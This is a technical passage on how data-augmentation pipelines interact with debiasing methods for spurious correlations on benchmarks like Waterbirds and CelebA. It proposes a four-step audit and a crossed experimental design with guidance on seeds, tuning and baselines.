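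This difference does not show up in the benchmark's worst-group scores for Waterbirds, because the benchmark defines groups by background alone. Standard training scored 84.2% on the worse background, far above the usual worst-group accuracy for this dataset. About 78% of the test birds on each background are landbirds, so, for example, a classifier that recognised 99% of landbirds on land but only 32% of waterbirds on land would still be right on 84% of the land images. These scores are therefore not comparable with SpuCo's, and they can make standard training look much less dependent on the background than it is.

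### Effects on the learned features

Augmentation could change what a network learns to represent, or only how much its final layer relies on each feature. Izmailov and colleagues tested the first possibility with five augmentation policies:

- no augmentation;
- random crops and flips;
- MixUp in addition to crops and flips;
- Random Erasing, which replaces rectangular blocks of the image with grey;
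- AugMix, which blends several randomly distorted copies of one image.

They trained standard networks with each policy on Waterbirds, CelebA, satellite photographs and chest X-rays. They then applied DFR and measured performance on the worst group, so the results reflect the features rather than the original final layer.

AugMix gave the best result on every dataset, but training without augmentation was competitive on all except the X-rays. MixUp helped on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it reduced worst-group accuracy from 42% to 30% on the satellite photographs, where the task is to identify land use or a type of building. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that blending such detailed images makes the task too hard.

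Augmentation had little room to improve the score on Waterbirds. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored 88.2% after last-layer retraining, with no earlier training on Waterbirds. Training on Waterbirds with crops and flips raised this to only 91–93%. A larger, more modern network with more pretraining data reached 97.2%, so the choice of starting model can affect the score more than the whole augmentation pipeline.

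In their abstract, Izmailov and colleagues give architecture and pretraining as examples of design decisions that greatly affect the features, but they don't mention augmentation. They later conclude that appropriate augmentation "can provide a small improvement". This fairly summarizes the results on three of the datasets, but not on the fourth, where MixUp caused a 12-point loss.

These small effects are consistent with the larger ones from SpuCo. Suppose a pipeline leaves the features unchanged but makes the original final layer give less weight to the background. Standard training's score would rise, but the score after retraining would stay the same, because retraining discards that layer.

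Weight decay had a similar effect on CelebA. Networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about five points below the best setting, but the highest accuracy after last-layer retraining. Izmailov and colleagues infer that strong weight decay reduces reliance on spurious features in the last layer without improving the features themselves. Crops and flips may work similarly on Waterbirds, but checking this would require each policy's scores before and after retraining.

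The paper also describes its pipeline inconsistently. The text defines the default policy as random crops and flips, but the code in the appendix labels those "no augmentation" and labels a fixed central crop "default". This is probably a labelling mistake. But according to a comment in the code, test images always receive the "no augmentation" transform, so anyone who followed the code and comment literally would randomly crop and flip the test images.

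### Transforms that cover part of the image

Random Erasing reduced the Waterbirds score after last-layer retraining. Izmailov and colleagues propose that an erased block is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background, because the bird is smaller. Training would then push the network to rely on the background. As evidence, they report that a classifier predicted the background from the network's features with a worst-group accuracy of 91.8 ± 0.1%, compared with 91.4 ± 0.5% without augmentation.

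The explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is very weak. The 0.4-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs of the unaugmented network, and the Random Erasing figure comes from only three runs. Even a reliable difference of that size would show only that the background was slightly easier to recover, not that the network used it more. The lower score could come entirely from hiding the bird, with no change in how the network represents the background. Erasing blocks only from the background, or only from the bird, would test the explanation better.

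#### Matching the transform to the cue

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) provide a more controlled comparison in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. They added artificial cues to chest X-rays showing either a collapsed lung or no disease, and to photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. The cue was faint noise across the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or one in a random place. They compared standard training with four versions that differed only in augmentation, along with Group DRO, JTT and their own new method.

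The results below are for training data in which the cue had a prevalence of 95%, the study's measure of how closely the cue tracked the label. Each score is the difference between the share of diseased cases the network detected when the cue agreed with the diagnosis and the share it detected when the cue disagreed. The largest possible score is 1. CutOut masks part of the image, and CutMix replaces part of it with a patch from another image.

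| Training | X-ray: noise | X-ray: fixed square | X-ray: random square | Skin: noise | Skin: fixed square | Skin: random square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| MixUp | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| CutOut | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| CutMix | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Rotations and flips | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
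| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| JTT | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.51 |

CutMix greatly reduced reliance on the squares but barely changed reliance on the noise, probably because a pasted patch can cover a square, or carry one into an image with a different diagnosis, while the noise remains visible everywhere outside the patch. Knowing that a pipeline includes CutMix therefore isn't enough to predict its effect on a benchmark.

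The effect of augmentation also depends on the dataset. The same rotations and flips reduced the score for the fixed square from 0.86 to 0.21 on skin photographs, but only from 0.91 to 0.78 on X-rays.

CutMix also worked when the cue matched the diagnosis in every training image. When the cue was a randomly placed square on X-rays, the difference in detection fell from 0.99 under standard training to 0.13. Methods that give more weight to images that contradict the cue can't help here, because there are no such images. Boland and colleagues report no results for Group DRO or JTT in this condition. CutMix must have worked by altering the cue or making it less useful.

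Augmentation can also increase reliance on a cue. When the cue was noise on skin photographs at 85% prevalence, standard training scored 0.27 without augmentation. All four augmentations raised the score, to between 0.49 with MixUp and 0.68 with rotations and flips. Even a network trained on clean images scored 0.41 when tested with this noise, so some of the score probably comes from damage to the images rather than a learned association.

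CutMix scored lower than Group DRO in all four comparisons involving squares at 95% prevalence, but that doesn't make it a better debiasing method. Boland and colleagues used recommended settings without tuning them for these datasets, and they did not report results for CutMix combined with Group DRO or JTT. The score also doesn't measure overall accuracy, so a network that missed half of the diseased cases regardless of the cue would get a perfect 0.

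## Auditing a benchmark and its pipeline before training

CutMix suppressed the squares in Boland and colleagues' images but not the noise, so a team has to check its own pipeline against its own benchmark. The four-step audit below needs only a few ordinary classifiers, so it takes much less compute than a full comparison of debiasing methods.

### Step 1: List every transform

The list should give each transform's strength and probability, and say whether it also runs on test images. It should include resizing and cropping. Many pipelines resize test images to 256 pixels square and keep the central 224, which cuts 16 pixels from each side. If the cue is a corner mark that fits inside those 16 pixels, the crop removes it from every test image, and the benchmark no longer measures reliance on it.

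Two pipelines can list the same transform but apply it at very different strengths. In the supplement to *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, Aminbeidokhti (2024) lists two ranges for shearing an image, a default of −0.3 to 0.3 and a wide range of −1.0 to 1.0. Aminbeidokhti found that standard augmentation matched or beat leading methods for generalising to new kinds of images when it used stronger transforms and rejected the most extreme augmented images.

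Random crop sizes also vary widely. Kirichenko and colleagues kept at least 70% of each image, but many ImageNet scripts keep as little as 8%. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested the effect of cropping on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. They define a network's shape bias as the share of images it classifies by shape, among those where it gets either the shape or the texture right. A standard network (ResNet-50) had a shape bias of 19.5% after training with random crops covering 8% to 100% of the image, and 28.4% with central crops. They suggest that small crops often cut through an object's outline, which makes texture the more reliable feature.

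#### Defaults in public code

Many comparisons use shared code whose default augmentation differs between datasets. DomainBed, a public testbed for methods meant to generalise to new domains, applies random crops, flips and colour jitter to training photographs and converts each to greyscale with 10% probability, but it applies no augmentation to its MNIST benchmarks. Standard training uses the same transforms as the other methods, so comparisons within DomainBed are matched on augmentation.

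*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023) evaluates DomainBed's versions of six methods on a new benchmark of generated dog pictures. Its description of tuning covers learning rate, weight decay, dropout and batch size but not transforms, so a reader has to look for those elsewhere.

The sample CelebA command in *group DRO*, a public copy of the Group DRO code, sets the learning rate, batch size and weight decay but doesn't enable augmentation. This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' report that they trained their image models without it. However, the code that loads the images may still resize and crop them. Joshi and colleagues don't name the transforms behind their augmented SpuCo scores, so reading the paper isn't enough to identify them. The safest approach is to record the exact version of the code and print the training and test transforms separately.

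#### Transforms inherited through pretraining

Most models for photographic benchmarks start from pretrained weights, and whoever produced those weights used their own augmentation pipeline, which won't appear in the script that trains on the benchmark. For example, *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) describes networks pretrained with flips, crops and colour jitter, then fine-tuned with only flips and crops.

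Colour jitter is especially common in contrastive pretraining, a self-supervised method that trains a network to match altered copies of an image. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a version that combines crops, colour distortion and blur. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so without colour distortion a network could match them by their colour histograms and learn little about the objects.

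Chen and colleagues found that increasing colour distortion from one-eighth to full strength raised SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of ordinary supervised training from 77.0% to 75.7%. Contrastive weights are therefore more likely than supervised ones to come from a pipeline that strongly distorts colour.

Hermann and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of several pretrained networks, retrained the later layers on ImageNet and measured shape bias. Shape bias was 21.9% for supervised pretraining and 37.0% for SimCLR. But supervised pretraining with SimCLR's augmentation gave 40.4%, so the difference probably comes from the augmentation and not from the contrastive objective. A team that downloads weights pretrained with this augmentation would inherit its effect on shape bias, at least until it fine-tunes them.

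The evidence on colour is mixed. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports that distorting the colours of test images, or converting them to greyscale, reduced accuracy less for contrastive models than for supervised ones. Yet it also describes contrastive features as more dependent on colour. Some of its analysis uses CIFAR-10 images selected because the supervised model classified them correctly and the unsupervised models all made the same mistake. That selection would exaggerate any weakness of the contrastive models.

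Fine-tuning can also restore features that pretraining suppressed. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks from random weights and from four kinds of pretrained weights, then retrained the last layer. Supervised pretraining gave the best worst-group accuracy, but contrastive pretraining was highly competitive on all four image datasets. One of these was CelebA, so colour distortion during pretraining evidently didn't stop the networks from learning hair colour.

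### Step 2: Predict what each transform changes

Next, the team names the cue and the core feature, then predicts how each transform will affect them. The table does this for five cases, with predictions based on the content of the images rather than on experiments.

In Corrupted CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, each class usually appears in training with its own kind of image damage, such as noise, blur or altered contrast. The last row covers datasets where a small mark in the corner predicts the label, like the hospital tokens in chest X-rays.

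| Benchmark | Colour jitter | Greyscale | Cropping | Erasing | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colored MNIST** (cue: colour; core: digit shape) | Removes the cue if hue can shift to any value; weak jitter keeps it | Removes the cue if applied to every image with equal channel weights | Keeps the cue; may cut off part of the digit | Keeps the cue; may hide part of the digit | Keeps the cue; softens the digit |
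| **Waterbirds** (cue: background; core: bird) | Changes colours in both; water and forest stay recognisable | Same as colour jitter | Large crops keep both; small ones may lose the bird | More likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background | Weakens the background's texture and the bird's markings |
| **CelebA hair colour** (cue: gender; core: hair colour) | Keeps the cue; damages the core feature | Keeps the cue; leaves only the hair's brightness | Tight crops may cut off the hair and keep the face | May hide hair or part of the face | Mostly keeps both |
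| **Corrupted CIFAR-10** (cue: kind of damage; core: object) | May mask altered contrast or brightness; keeps blur and most noise | Hides changes in colour saturation; keeps most other damage | Keeps the cue; may cut off part of the object | Keeps the cue outside the block; may hide the object | May hide noise; also blurs the object |
| **Corner mark** (cue: mark; core: the rest of the image that defines the label) | Keeps the cue unless its colour is what matters | Same as colour jitter | Removes the cue when the crop misses the corner | Removes the cue when the block covers it | May remove fine lettering; keeps a large mark |

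Colour jitter has opposite effects on Colored MNIST and CelebA. A random hue shift across the full colour circle hides a digit's original colour but not its shape. In CelebA, the same shift turns blond and brown hair green or purple, so a network can tell them apart only by brightness and saturation. Because the person's gender stays as visible as before, strong jitter could make a CelebA model rely more on this spurious cue.

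The audit entry again depends on the strength of the augmentation. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020) applies colour jitter to 80% of images and greyscale to 20%, which is heavy colour distortion by most standards. But the jitter shifts hue by at most a tenth of the hue circle, too little to make a red digit look green.

A transform that usually removes the cue may still leave it usable. For example, if a 224-pixel square image has a 20-pixel square mark in one corner, about 72% of random square crops covering 70% of the image's area will miss the mark completely. The other 28% show at least part of it, and in those crops it predicts the label as well as before. If the test images are uncropped, a model trained on these crops can rely on the mark in all of them, just as a model trained with occasional greyscale can still rely on colour.

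None of the augmentations in the table reliably removes the Waterbirds background while leaving the bird intact. This is consistent with the complaint in *Better May Not Be Fairer* (Chiu, 2023) that coarse operations such as flipping, rotating and blurring address only limited aspects of spurious correlations.

### Step 3: Measure what the transformed images still contain

Predictions like these can be wrong, so the team should measure the decodability of both attributes:

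1. Collect images in which all groups are equally large, and hold some back for testing. If the groups are unequal, a classifier can guess the cue from the core feature.
2. Apply the pipeline to the remaining images. Train one classifier to predict the cue and another, of the same design, to predict the core feature.
3. Test both classifiers on the held-back images, first with the pipeline and then without it.
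4. Repeat the training without the pipeline, to find out how recoverable each attribute was to begin with.

If the cue classifier stays as accurate as the one trained without the pipeline, the pipeline preserves the cue. If it falls to chance on both versions of the test images, the pipeline has probably removed the cue. If the other classifier becomes much less accurate, the pipeline damages the core feature.

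Testing on both augmented and unaugmented images finds a problem that would not show in a single score. In the hue calculation with a jitter of 0.3, a classifier recovers the original colour of 78% of jittered digits but of all unjittered ones, so a model trained with this pipeline can still rely on colour at test time.

A cue classifier can score low even when the cue is present. A classifier trained only on grey images may fail on coloured images because they are unfamiliar, and a small classifier may miss a cue that a larger network would find. The cue classifier should therefore be at least as capable as the models in the planned comparison and have enough images to learn from.

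As a precedent, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on the same images twice, first to classify shape and then to classify texture. In one of their three datasets, "texture" meant the kind of noise, fog or blur added to a photograph, much like the cue in Corrupted CIFAR-10. For two of the datasets, they warn against comparing shape and texture scores directly, because nobody knows how accurately a perfect classifier could recover either attribute. For the same reason, an audit should compare each attribute's score with its own score before augmentation, not with the other attribute's score.

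#### Probing a trained model's features

The procedure above measures what is in the images. Izmailov and colleagues measure what a network has kept by retraining its last layer as in DFR, but to predict the cue instead of the label. They report the retrained layer's accuracy on the worst group.

A team can apply this probe to the pretrained network and again after a trial run of standard training. If a classifier recovers colour easily from the images but not from the pretrained features, the pretraining pipeline may be responsible. Comparing the two networks is useful because training on the benchmark can change the result. Izmailov and colleagues found that gender became harder to recover from many networks as they trained on CelebA, whereas training on Waterbirds had no consistent effect on how well the background could be recovered.

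High decoding accuracy doesn't show that a network uses the cue. Hermann and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the features of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and recovered shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. Yet when an image's shape and texture conflicted, the network usually classified it by texture, with a shape bias of 37.5%.

### Step 4: Confirm that standard training relies on the cue

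The last step is to run standard training without optional augmentation and check whether the model's mistakes follow the spurious cue. If they don't, the benchmark can't show whether a debiasing method or a pipeline reduces reliance on the cue.

Lynch and colleagues did this check on Spawrious, which has four dog breeds and six kinds of background. All their methods scored 98–99% when the test backgrounds followed the training pattern. In one of the hard versions, they tested each breed on a background that had appeared only with another breed in training, and the score for standard training fell to 71.3% with the larger of their two main networks.

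That fall alone doesn't prove that the network used the background, because dogs might be harder to recognise in the new scenes. The pattern of errors is better evidence. The most common mistake was labelling a dachshund as a Labrador, and the dachshunds in the test set stood in snow, which had appeared only behind Labradors in training.

One training run isn't enough for this check. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained ten copies of each of four models and tested them after every pass through the training data, on images with altered or missing texture. Accuracy varied widely between copies. It also varied within a single run, even between versions of the network with similar validation scores. A team should therefore repeat standard training with several random seeds and decide in advance which version of each network to test.

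#### A check by editing the inputs

A more direct test is to remove the cue from individual examples and measure how the predictions change. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of certain words, and a statistical filter keeps those that predict a label. The same language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern, and a different model checks that the correct label hasn't changed. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label falls reliably, and by more than three percentage points on average, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern.

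They applied this check to two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, though both were trained on the same data. A team should therefore run the check on the model it plans to use, since a published result for another model may not hold for it.

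The pattern with the strongest link to a label failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model may not use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this result is better read as inconclusive because they had only 27 suitable pairs of original and edited examples. The average fall in confidence was 7.4 points, about the same as for some patterns that passed with more pairs.

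#### Debiasing against the wrong features

Ravuru and Srivastava also show what can happen when researchers skip this step. They trained BERT to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Their statistical filter found ten patterns that strongly predicted the label, all based on words such as "terrible" and "superb". Eight appeared in enough reviews to test, and none passed. Removing them changed the model's confidence by less than one point on average.

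They then debiased the model against those eight patterns anyway. Seven of the eight training procedures stayed within half a point of standard training's 92.1% accuracy on IMDB. The eighth, LEACE, erases the directions in a model's features that predict the chosen patterns, and it reduced accuracy to 72.2%.

Results on other datasets were mostly flat or worse. DFR lowered accuracy on tweets from 79.0% to 75.3% but raised it by about a point on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts. SCER, which penalises reliance on a chosen direction in the features, raised accuracy on tweets by about a point. These are single runs of one model, so the small differences are weak evidence.

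The patterns were poor targets because words like "terrible" help express a review's sentiment. That makes them part of the core feature, so step 2 should have ruled them out as cues. BERT may still use such words even though they failed the editing test. IMDB reviews are long, and every edit had to keep the review's overall sentiment, so plenty of other evidence remained. LEACE's 20-point loss suggests that the model depended on the information LEACE erased.

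## Designing a comparison that separates method from pipeline

An audit shows whether a team's pipeline preserves or removes the cue, but not how much of a test score comes from the pipeline and how much from the debiasing method. To measure that, the team has to train each method with more than one pipeline and keep everything else the same.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, researchers run every method, including standard training, with every augmentation pipeline. Three pipelines cover the main possibilities: one without augmentation, one that preserves the spurious cue, and one that removes it.

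Training without augmentation shows how each method performs on the original images. It also makes the new results easier to compare with older ones, because several well-known papers, including the one that introduced Waterbirds, used no augmentation.

The cue-preserving pipeline gives the most useful estimate of a method's value. People who need a debiasing method usually can't remove the cue by hand, so they train with crops, flips and other general-purpose transforms that leave it in place. When standard training uses the same pipeline, it gets the same benefits unrelated to the cue, such as less memorisation of individual images.

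With the cue-removing pipeline, a debiasing method should gain very little over standard training. If it still gains a lot, either some of the cue remains or the method is improving something else. For example, sampling all groups equally also balances the classes, which could help with a rare class even without the cue.

The two augmented pipelines should be as alike as possible apart from their effect on the cue. On Colored MNIST, both could shift the digit by a few pixels and alter its colour. One would pick a hue at random, and the other would keep the original red or green and vary only its brightness. All the models should be tested on the same images, with the cue intact. This is a reason to prefer random hues to greyscale, which would require grey test images.

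Some benchmarks have no ready-made cue-removing transform. A team using Waterbirds could paste each cut-out bird onto a new random background every time it appears in training. But no simple transform hides a person's gender in CelebA without also altering the hair, so a team may have to omit the cue-removing pipeline there. It should then report that it hasn't measured how the debiasing methods interact with cue removal.

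On a synthetic benchmark, the result from augmentation that removes the cue serves as a reference point and isn't ranked against the other methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe augmentation as "feature removal". They consider it "off-limits" to rotate the training images of Rotated MNIST, because the experimenters already know that rotation changes at test time. Their DomainBed suite therefore leaves its MNIST benchmarks unaugmented. This rule is sensible for ranking methods, but it excludes the augmented runs that would show how each method's gain depends on the cue. A crossed design includes those runs and labels them as diagnostic.

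#### What to drop when compute is short

Two methods and three pipelines make six combinations. If that is too many, the team can drop the runs without augmentation, because the other two pipelines are enough to isolate the effect of the cue. A team with many debiasing methods can run all of them with the cue-preserving pipeline and only the best few with the cue-removing one. It should then rerun those few with fresh seeds, because selecting the highest scores favors runs that had lucky seeds.

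Every pipeline needs a standard training run, because each method's gain is calculated against it. The chosen debiasing methods also need runs with both pipelines. SpuCo apparently had no score for JTT with augmentation, so its table couldn't show how much of JTT's advantage would remain.

### Splitting the credit

The following worst-group accuracies are invented. "Without cue removal" means the cue-preserving pipeline.

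| | Without cue removal | With cue removal | Effect of cue removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 78% | +38 |
| Debiasing method | 75% | 80% | +5 |
| Method's gain | +35 | +2 | −33 |

A paper that introduced the method and the cue-removing pipeline together could report an improvement from 40% to 80%. That 40-point gain would not show that the method adds 35 points when the cue is present but only 2 when the pipeline has removed it, an interaction of −33 points.

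The interaction is negative because the method and the pipeline solve the same problem. The method's gain shrinks in relative terms as well as in percentage points. Without cue removal, the method eliminates 58% of standard training's worst-group errors (35 of 60 points), and with cue removal it eliminates 9% (2 of 22).

How much credit the method gets depends on whether it is added before or after the pipeline. Starting from standard training, a team that adds the pipeline first would credit the pipeline with 38 points and the method with 2. A team that adds the method first would credit the method with 35 points and the pipeline with 5. Both calculations correctly divide the same 40-point gain.

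Averaging over the two orders gives the method 18.5 points, (35 + 2) / 2, and the pipeline 21.5 points, (38 + 5) / 2. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It treats the two changes evenly, but it is a poor guide to the method's effect because the method doesn't gain 18.5 points with either pipeline. Readers need the 35-point figure if they can't remove the cue and the 2-point figure if they can, so a paper should report both gains even if it also reports the average.

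*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this dependence on order, although between two parts of a debiasing method and not in a pipeline. The method, D2CP, predicts the cue in each training image and then applies Group DRO to the resulting groups. One part, cross-projection, takes the features used to predict the label and removes whatever a second classifier uses to predict the cue, then does the reverse for the features used to predict the cue. Another part adds group labels produced by an older method, XRM.

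On Waterbirds, adding cross-projection lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.3 points without the XRM labels (from 85.6% to 83.3%) and raised it by 3.9 points with them (from 86.9% to 90.8%). Testing cross-projection in only one of these settings would have shown only the loss or only the gain.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Two runs of the same method with the same pipeline rarely get the same score, because the starting weights of new layers, the order of the images and the random transforms all vary. Suppose these differences give worst-group accuracy a standard deviation of σ, and the team makes n independent runs of every combination. A method's gain is a difference between two averages, while the interaction involves four. Their standard errors are

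SE(gain) = σ√(2/n)

SE(interaction) = σ√(4/n)

With a standard deviation of 3 points, the formulas give:

| Seeds per combination | Standard error of a method's gain | Standard error of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 18 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 36 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In the invented example, three seeds would be enough to detect the interaction, which is more than nine standard errors from zero. They would provide almost no evidence about the two-point gain with cue removal, which is smaller than its standard error. With 18 seeds, that gain would still be only two standard errors from zero, and running 18 seeds for each of the four combinations would take 72 training runs, not counting tuning.

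A standard deviation of three points is realistic, though it varies considerably between methods. In the ablations by Zhao and colleagues, each run with three seeds, standard training had a standard deviation of 2.8 points on Waterbirds and 4.5 on CelebA, while the full D2CP method had about 0.3 on both. When standard deviations differ this much, extra runs of standard training reduce the uncertainty more than extra runs of the debiasing method.

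Pairing the runs can reduce the number of seeds needed. If the method and standard training start from the same weights and see the images in the same order, a lucky seed may raise both scores. If the paired scores have correlation r, the standard error of the gain is σ√(2(1 − r)/n). With r = 0.5, a standard error of one point would require 9 seeds instead of 18. Pairing is especially natural for last-layer retraining, which already starts from a standard model.

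Running more seeds doesn't reduce the sampling error from a small test group. CelebA has only 180 blond men in its test set, so an accuracy of 80% on that group has a sampling error of about 3 points. At the same accuracy, the error is about 1.6 points for the 642 test images of waterbirds on land. Zhao and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST in which the smallest test group has 46 images, so one extra mistake lowers that group's accuracy by more than 2 points. Comparing two methods on the same images cancels some of this error, but the remaining difference may not hold on new images.

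### Matching the tuning and model selection

A crossed design isolates the pipeline only if nothing else changes along with it. The number of settings each method gets to try is easy to overlook. Suppose a method has many equally good settings and its validation scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 5 runs will score about 3.5 points above the average, and the best of 50 about 6.7. A method with the larger search would appear about 3 points better on validation data even if it were no better. Some of that advantage could carry over to the test set, because the search may have found a network that happened to turn out well.

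The team should run a separate hyperparameter search for each combination of method and pipeline, with the same number of trials. Reusing one combination's settings for the others would favour that combination, since a learning rate or weight decay that suits unaugmented images may not suit augmented ones. If the debiasing method has a parameter of its own, the trials used to tune it count towards that same number.

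The augmentation strength should not be part of the search. If the team tunes hue jitter on group-labelled validation images whose colours are balanced across the labels, the search will probably select jitter strong enough to make colour useless, which would turn a cue-preserving pipeline into a cue-removing one. The team can avoid this by fixing the pipelines before looking at any scores.

#### The lesson from DomainBed

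Researchers in domain generalisation, which develops methods for kinds of data absent from training, faced this problem early. They had published dozens of methods but tested them with different networks, benchmarks and ways of choosing settings. In the 2021 version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared standard training with 13 of these methods on seven benchmarks. They gave every method the same augmentation and a random search over 20 settings for each test domain. They repeated the entire study three times, including the searches, so that their error bars would reflect chance variation in tuning as well as in training.

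The DomainBed experiments used three rules for choosing settings. When settings were chosen using validation images from the training domains or from the test domain, no method beat standard training by more than one point on average. When they were chosen by holding out one training domain at a time, the best method was 1.8 points ahead. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, credits DomainBed with setting a standard for details such as the network, the data split and the augmentation.

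DomainBed's small margins may not hold for debiasing methods in general. Of its seven benchmarks, only Colored MNIST was designed so that the relationship between a cue and the label changes across domains. In addition, DomainBed's version of Group DRO gives extra weight to domains with high loss rather than to groups defined by the label and a cue. The small margins are therefore compatible with Group DRO's large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA.

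Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also trained standard models with and without augmentation on the five photographic benchmarks. With the larger of their two networks, augmentation raised average accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.3%, with gains on two benchmarks and losses on three. On Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, whereas the best method in the main comparison beat standard training there by only 2.5. Both differences are within about one and a half standard errors of zero, but they show that an unmatched pipeline could easily change the ranking on a single benchmark. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz didn't train the other methods without augmentation, so the experiment can't show whether any method's gain depended on it.

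The rule for choosing settings affected one method's gain much more. On Colored MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each of the three sets in turn and averaged the results:

| How the final settings were chosen | Standard training | IRM | IRM's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images from the training domains | 51.5% | 52.0% | 0.5 |
| Holding out one training domain at a time | 36.7% | 40.3% | 3.6 |
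| Validation images from the test domain | 57.8% | 67.7% | 9.9 |

IRM gains almost ten points over standard training when both are tuned on images from the test domain, and almost nothing when both are tuned on validation images from the training domains. Comparing IRM tuned on the test domain (67.7%) with standard training tuned on the training domains (51.5%) would inflate the gain to 16.2 points. Only 9.9 of those points come from IRM, because standard training gains the other 6.3 when it is also tuned on the test domain. An unmatched pipeline can inflate a method's gain in the same way. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider tuning on the test domain a valid way to benchmark methods, and recommend that researchers clearly label any results that rely on it.

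#### Tuning to the test distribution

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, found similar problems in research on debiasing. They point out that papers often tune methods on the test distribution, and that one comparison on CelebA set a method using an 18-layer network against another using a 50-layer one. To test how much the tuning data matter, they chose settings by a weighted average of the accuracies in each group:

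Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α Acc_g / Σ p_g^α

Here Acc_g is the accuracy on group g and p_g is that group's share of the data. With α = 1, each group counts in proportion to its size, as in an ordinary average over data with the same group shares as the training set. With α = 0, all groups count equally, and with α = −1, the smallest group counts most. On CelebA, using the training shares, blond men would get about 1% of the weight at α = 1, 25% at α = 0 and 91% at α = −1.

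They trained nine versions of each method, with different learning rates and weight decays, and used seven values of α between −1 and 2 to choose among them. For Group DRO and two other methods that use labels for the cue, accuracy on blond men depended heavily on α. The two methods least affected by α did no better than standard training. These CelebA results come from single runs, so some of the variation may be noise. Still, they suggest that much of a method's published gain can come from validation data that resemble the test set.

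The results also depended heavily on the benchmark, even though all methods on a given benchmark used the same network and hyperparameter search. On CelebA, Group DRO's average accuracy across groups was 8.2 points higher than standard training's. On Biased MNIST, a digit benchmark with seven different cues, it was 14.8 points lower than standard training's when Group DRO had labels for only one cue at a time. A crossed design on a single benchmark would not have shown this difference.

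Early stopping and the use of validation group labels should also match, for the same reasons. If the debiasing method stops training at the point of highest worst-group validation accuracy, standard training should too, since early stopping accounted for all of Group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds in one earlier comparison. To test a method without any group labels, a team can choose settings by worst-class accuracy instead, and should do the same for standard training.

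#### Starting weights

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, show how much a gain can depend on pretraining. Their method estimates how uncertain a standard model is about each image, then retrains the last layer with more weight on the mistakes about which the model was least certain. They tested it on Waterbirds with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained on one of two versions of ImageNet:

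| Pretraining data | Standard training | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 49.4% | 86.4% | 37.0 |
| ImageNet-21K, the larger version | 69.9% | 86.8% | 16.9 |

The new method scored almost the same with both sets of weights, but its gain over standard training was 20 points smaller with the larger pretraining set because standard training improved so much. The paper reports no standard deviations for these runs, but noise of the usual size is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Comparing the method pretrained on the larger set with standard training pretrained on the smaller one would have shown a gain of 37.4 points, more than twice the gain when both use the larger set.

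### Baseline scores copied from other papers

Rerunning a dozen methods takes a lot of compute, so many papers copy published scores. Zhao and colleagues, for example, take baseline results "from the original papers whenever available". They do this to be fair to earlier work, since each method then appears with the score its own authors obtained. Copying scores protects the baselines from careless reimplementation, but each score then comes with its own network, pipeline and hyperparameter search.

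D2CP uses a vision transformer with frozen weights and trains only a small set of added inputs and the final classifiers. The JTT scores in the D2CP paper's table, 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, match those that Ye and colleagues list for a ResNet-50, a different kind of network. This mismatch makes small differences between rows hard to interpret. It doesn't necessarily favour D2CP, because in Ye and colleagues' experiments standard training did worse on Waterbirds with a vision transformer than with a ResNet-50.

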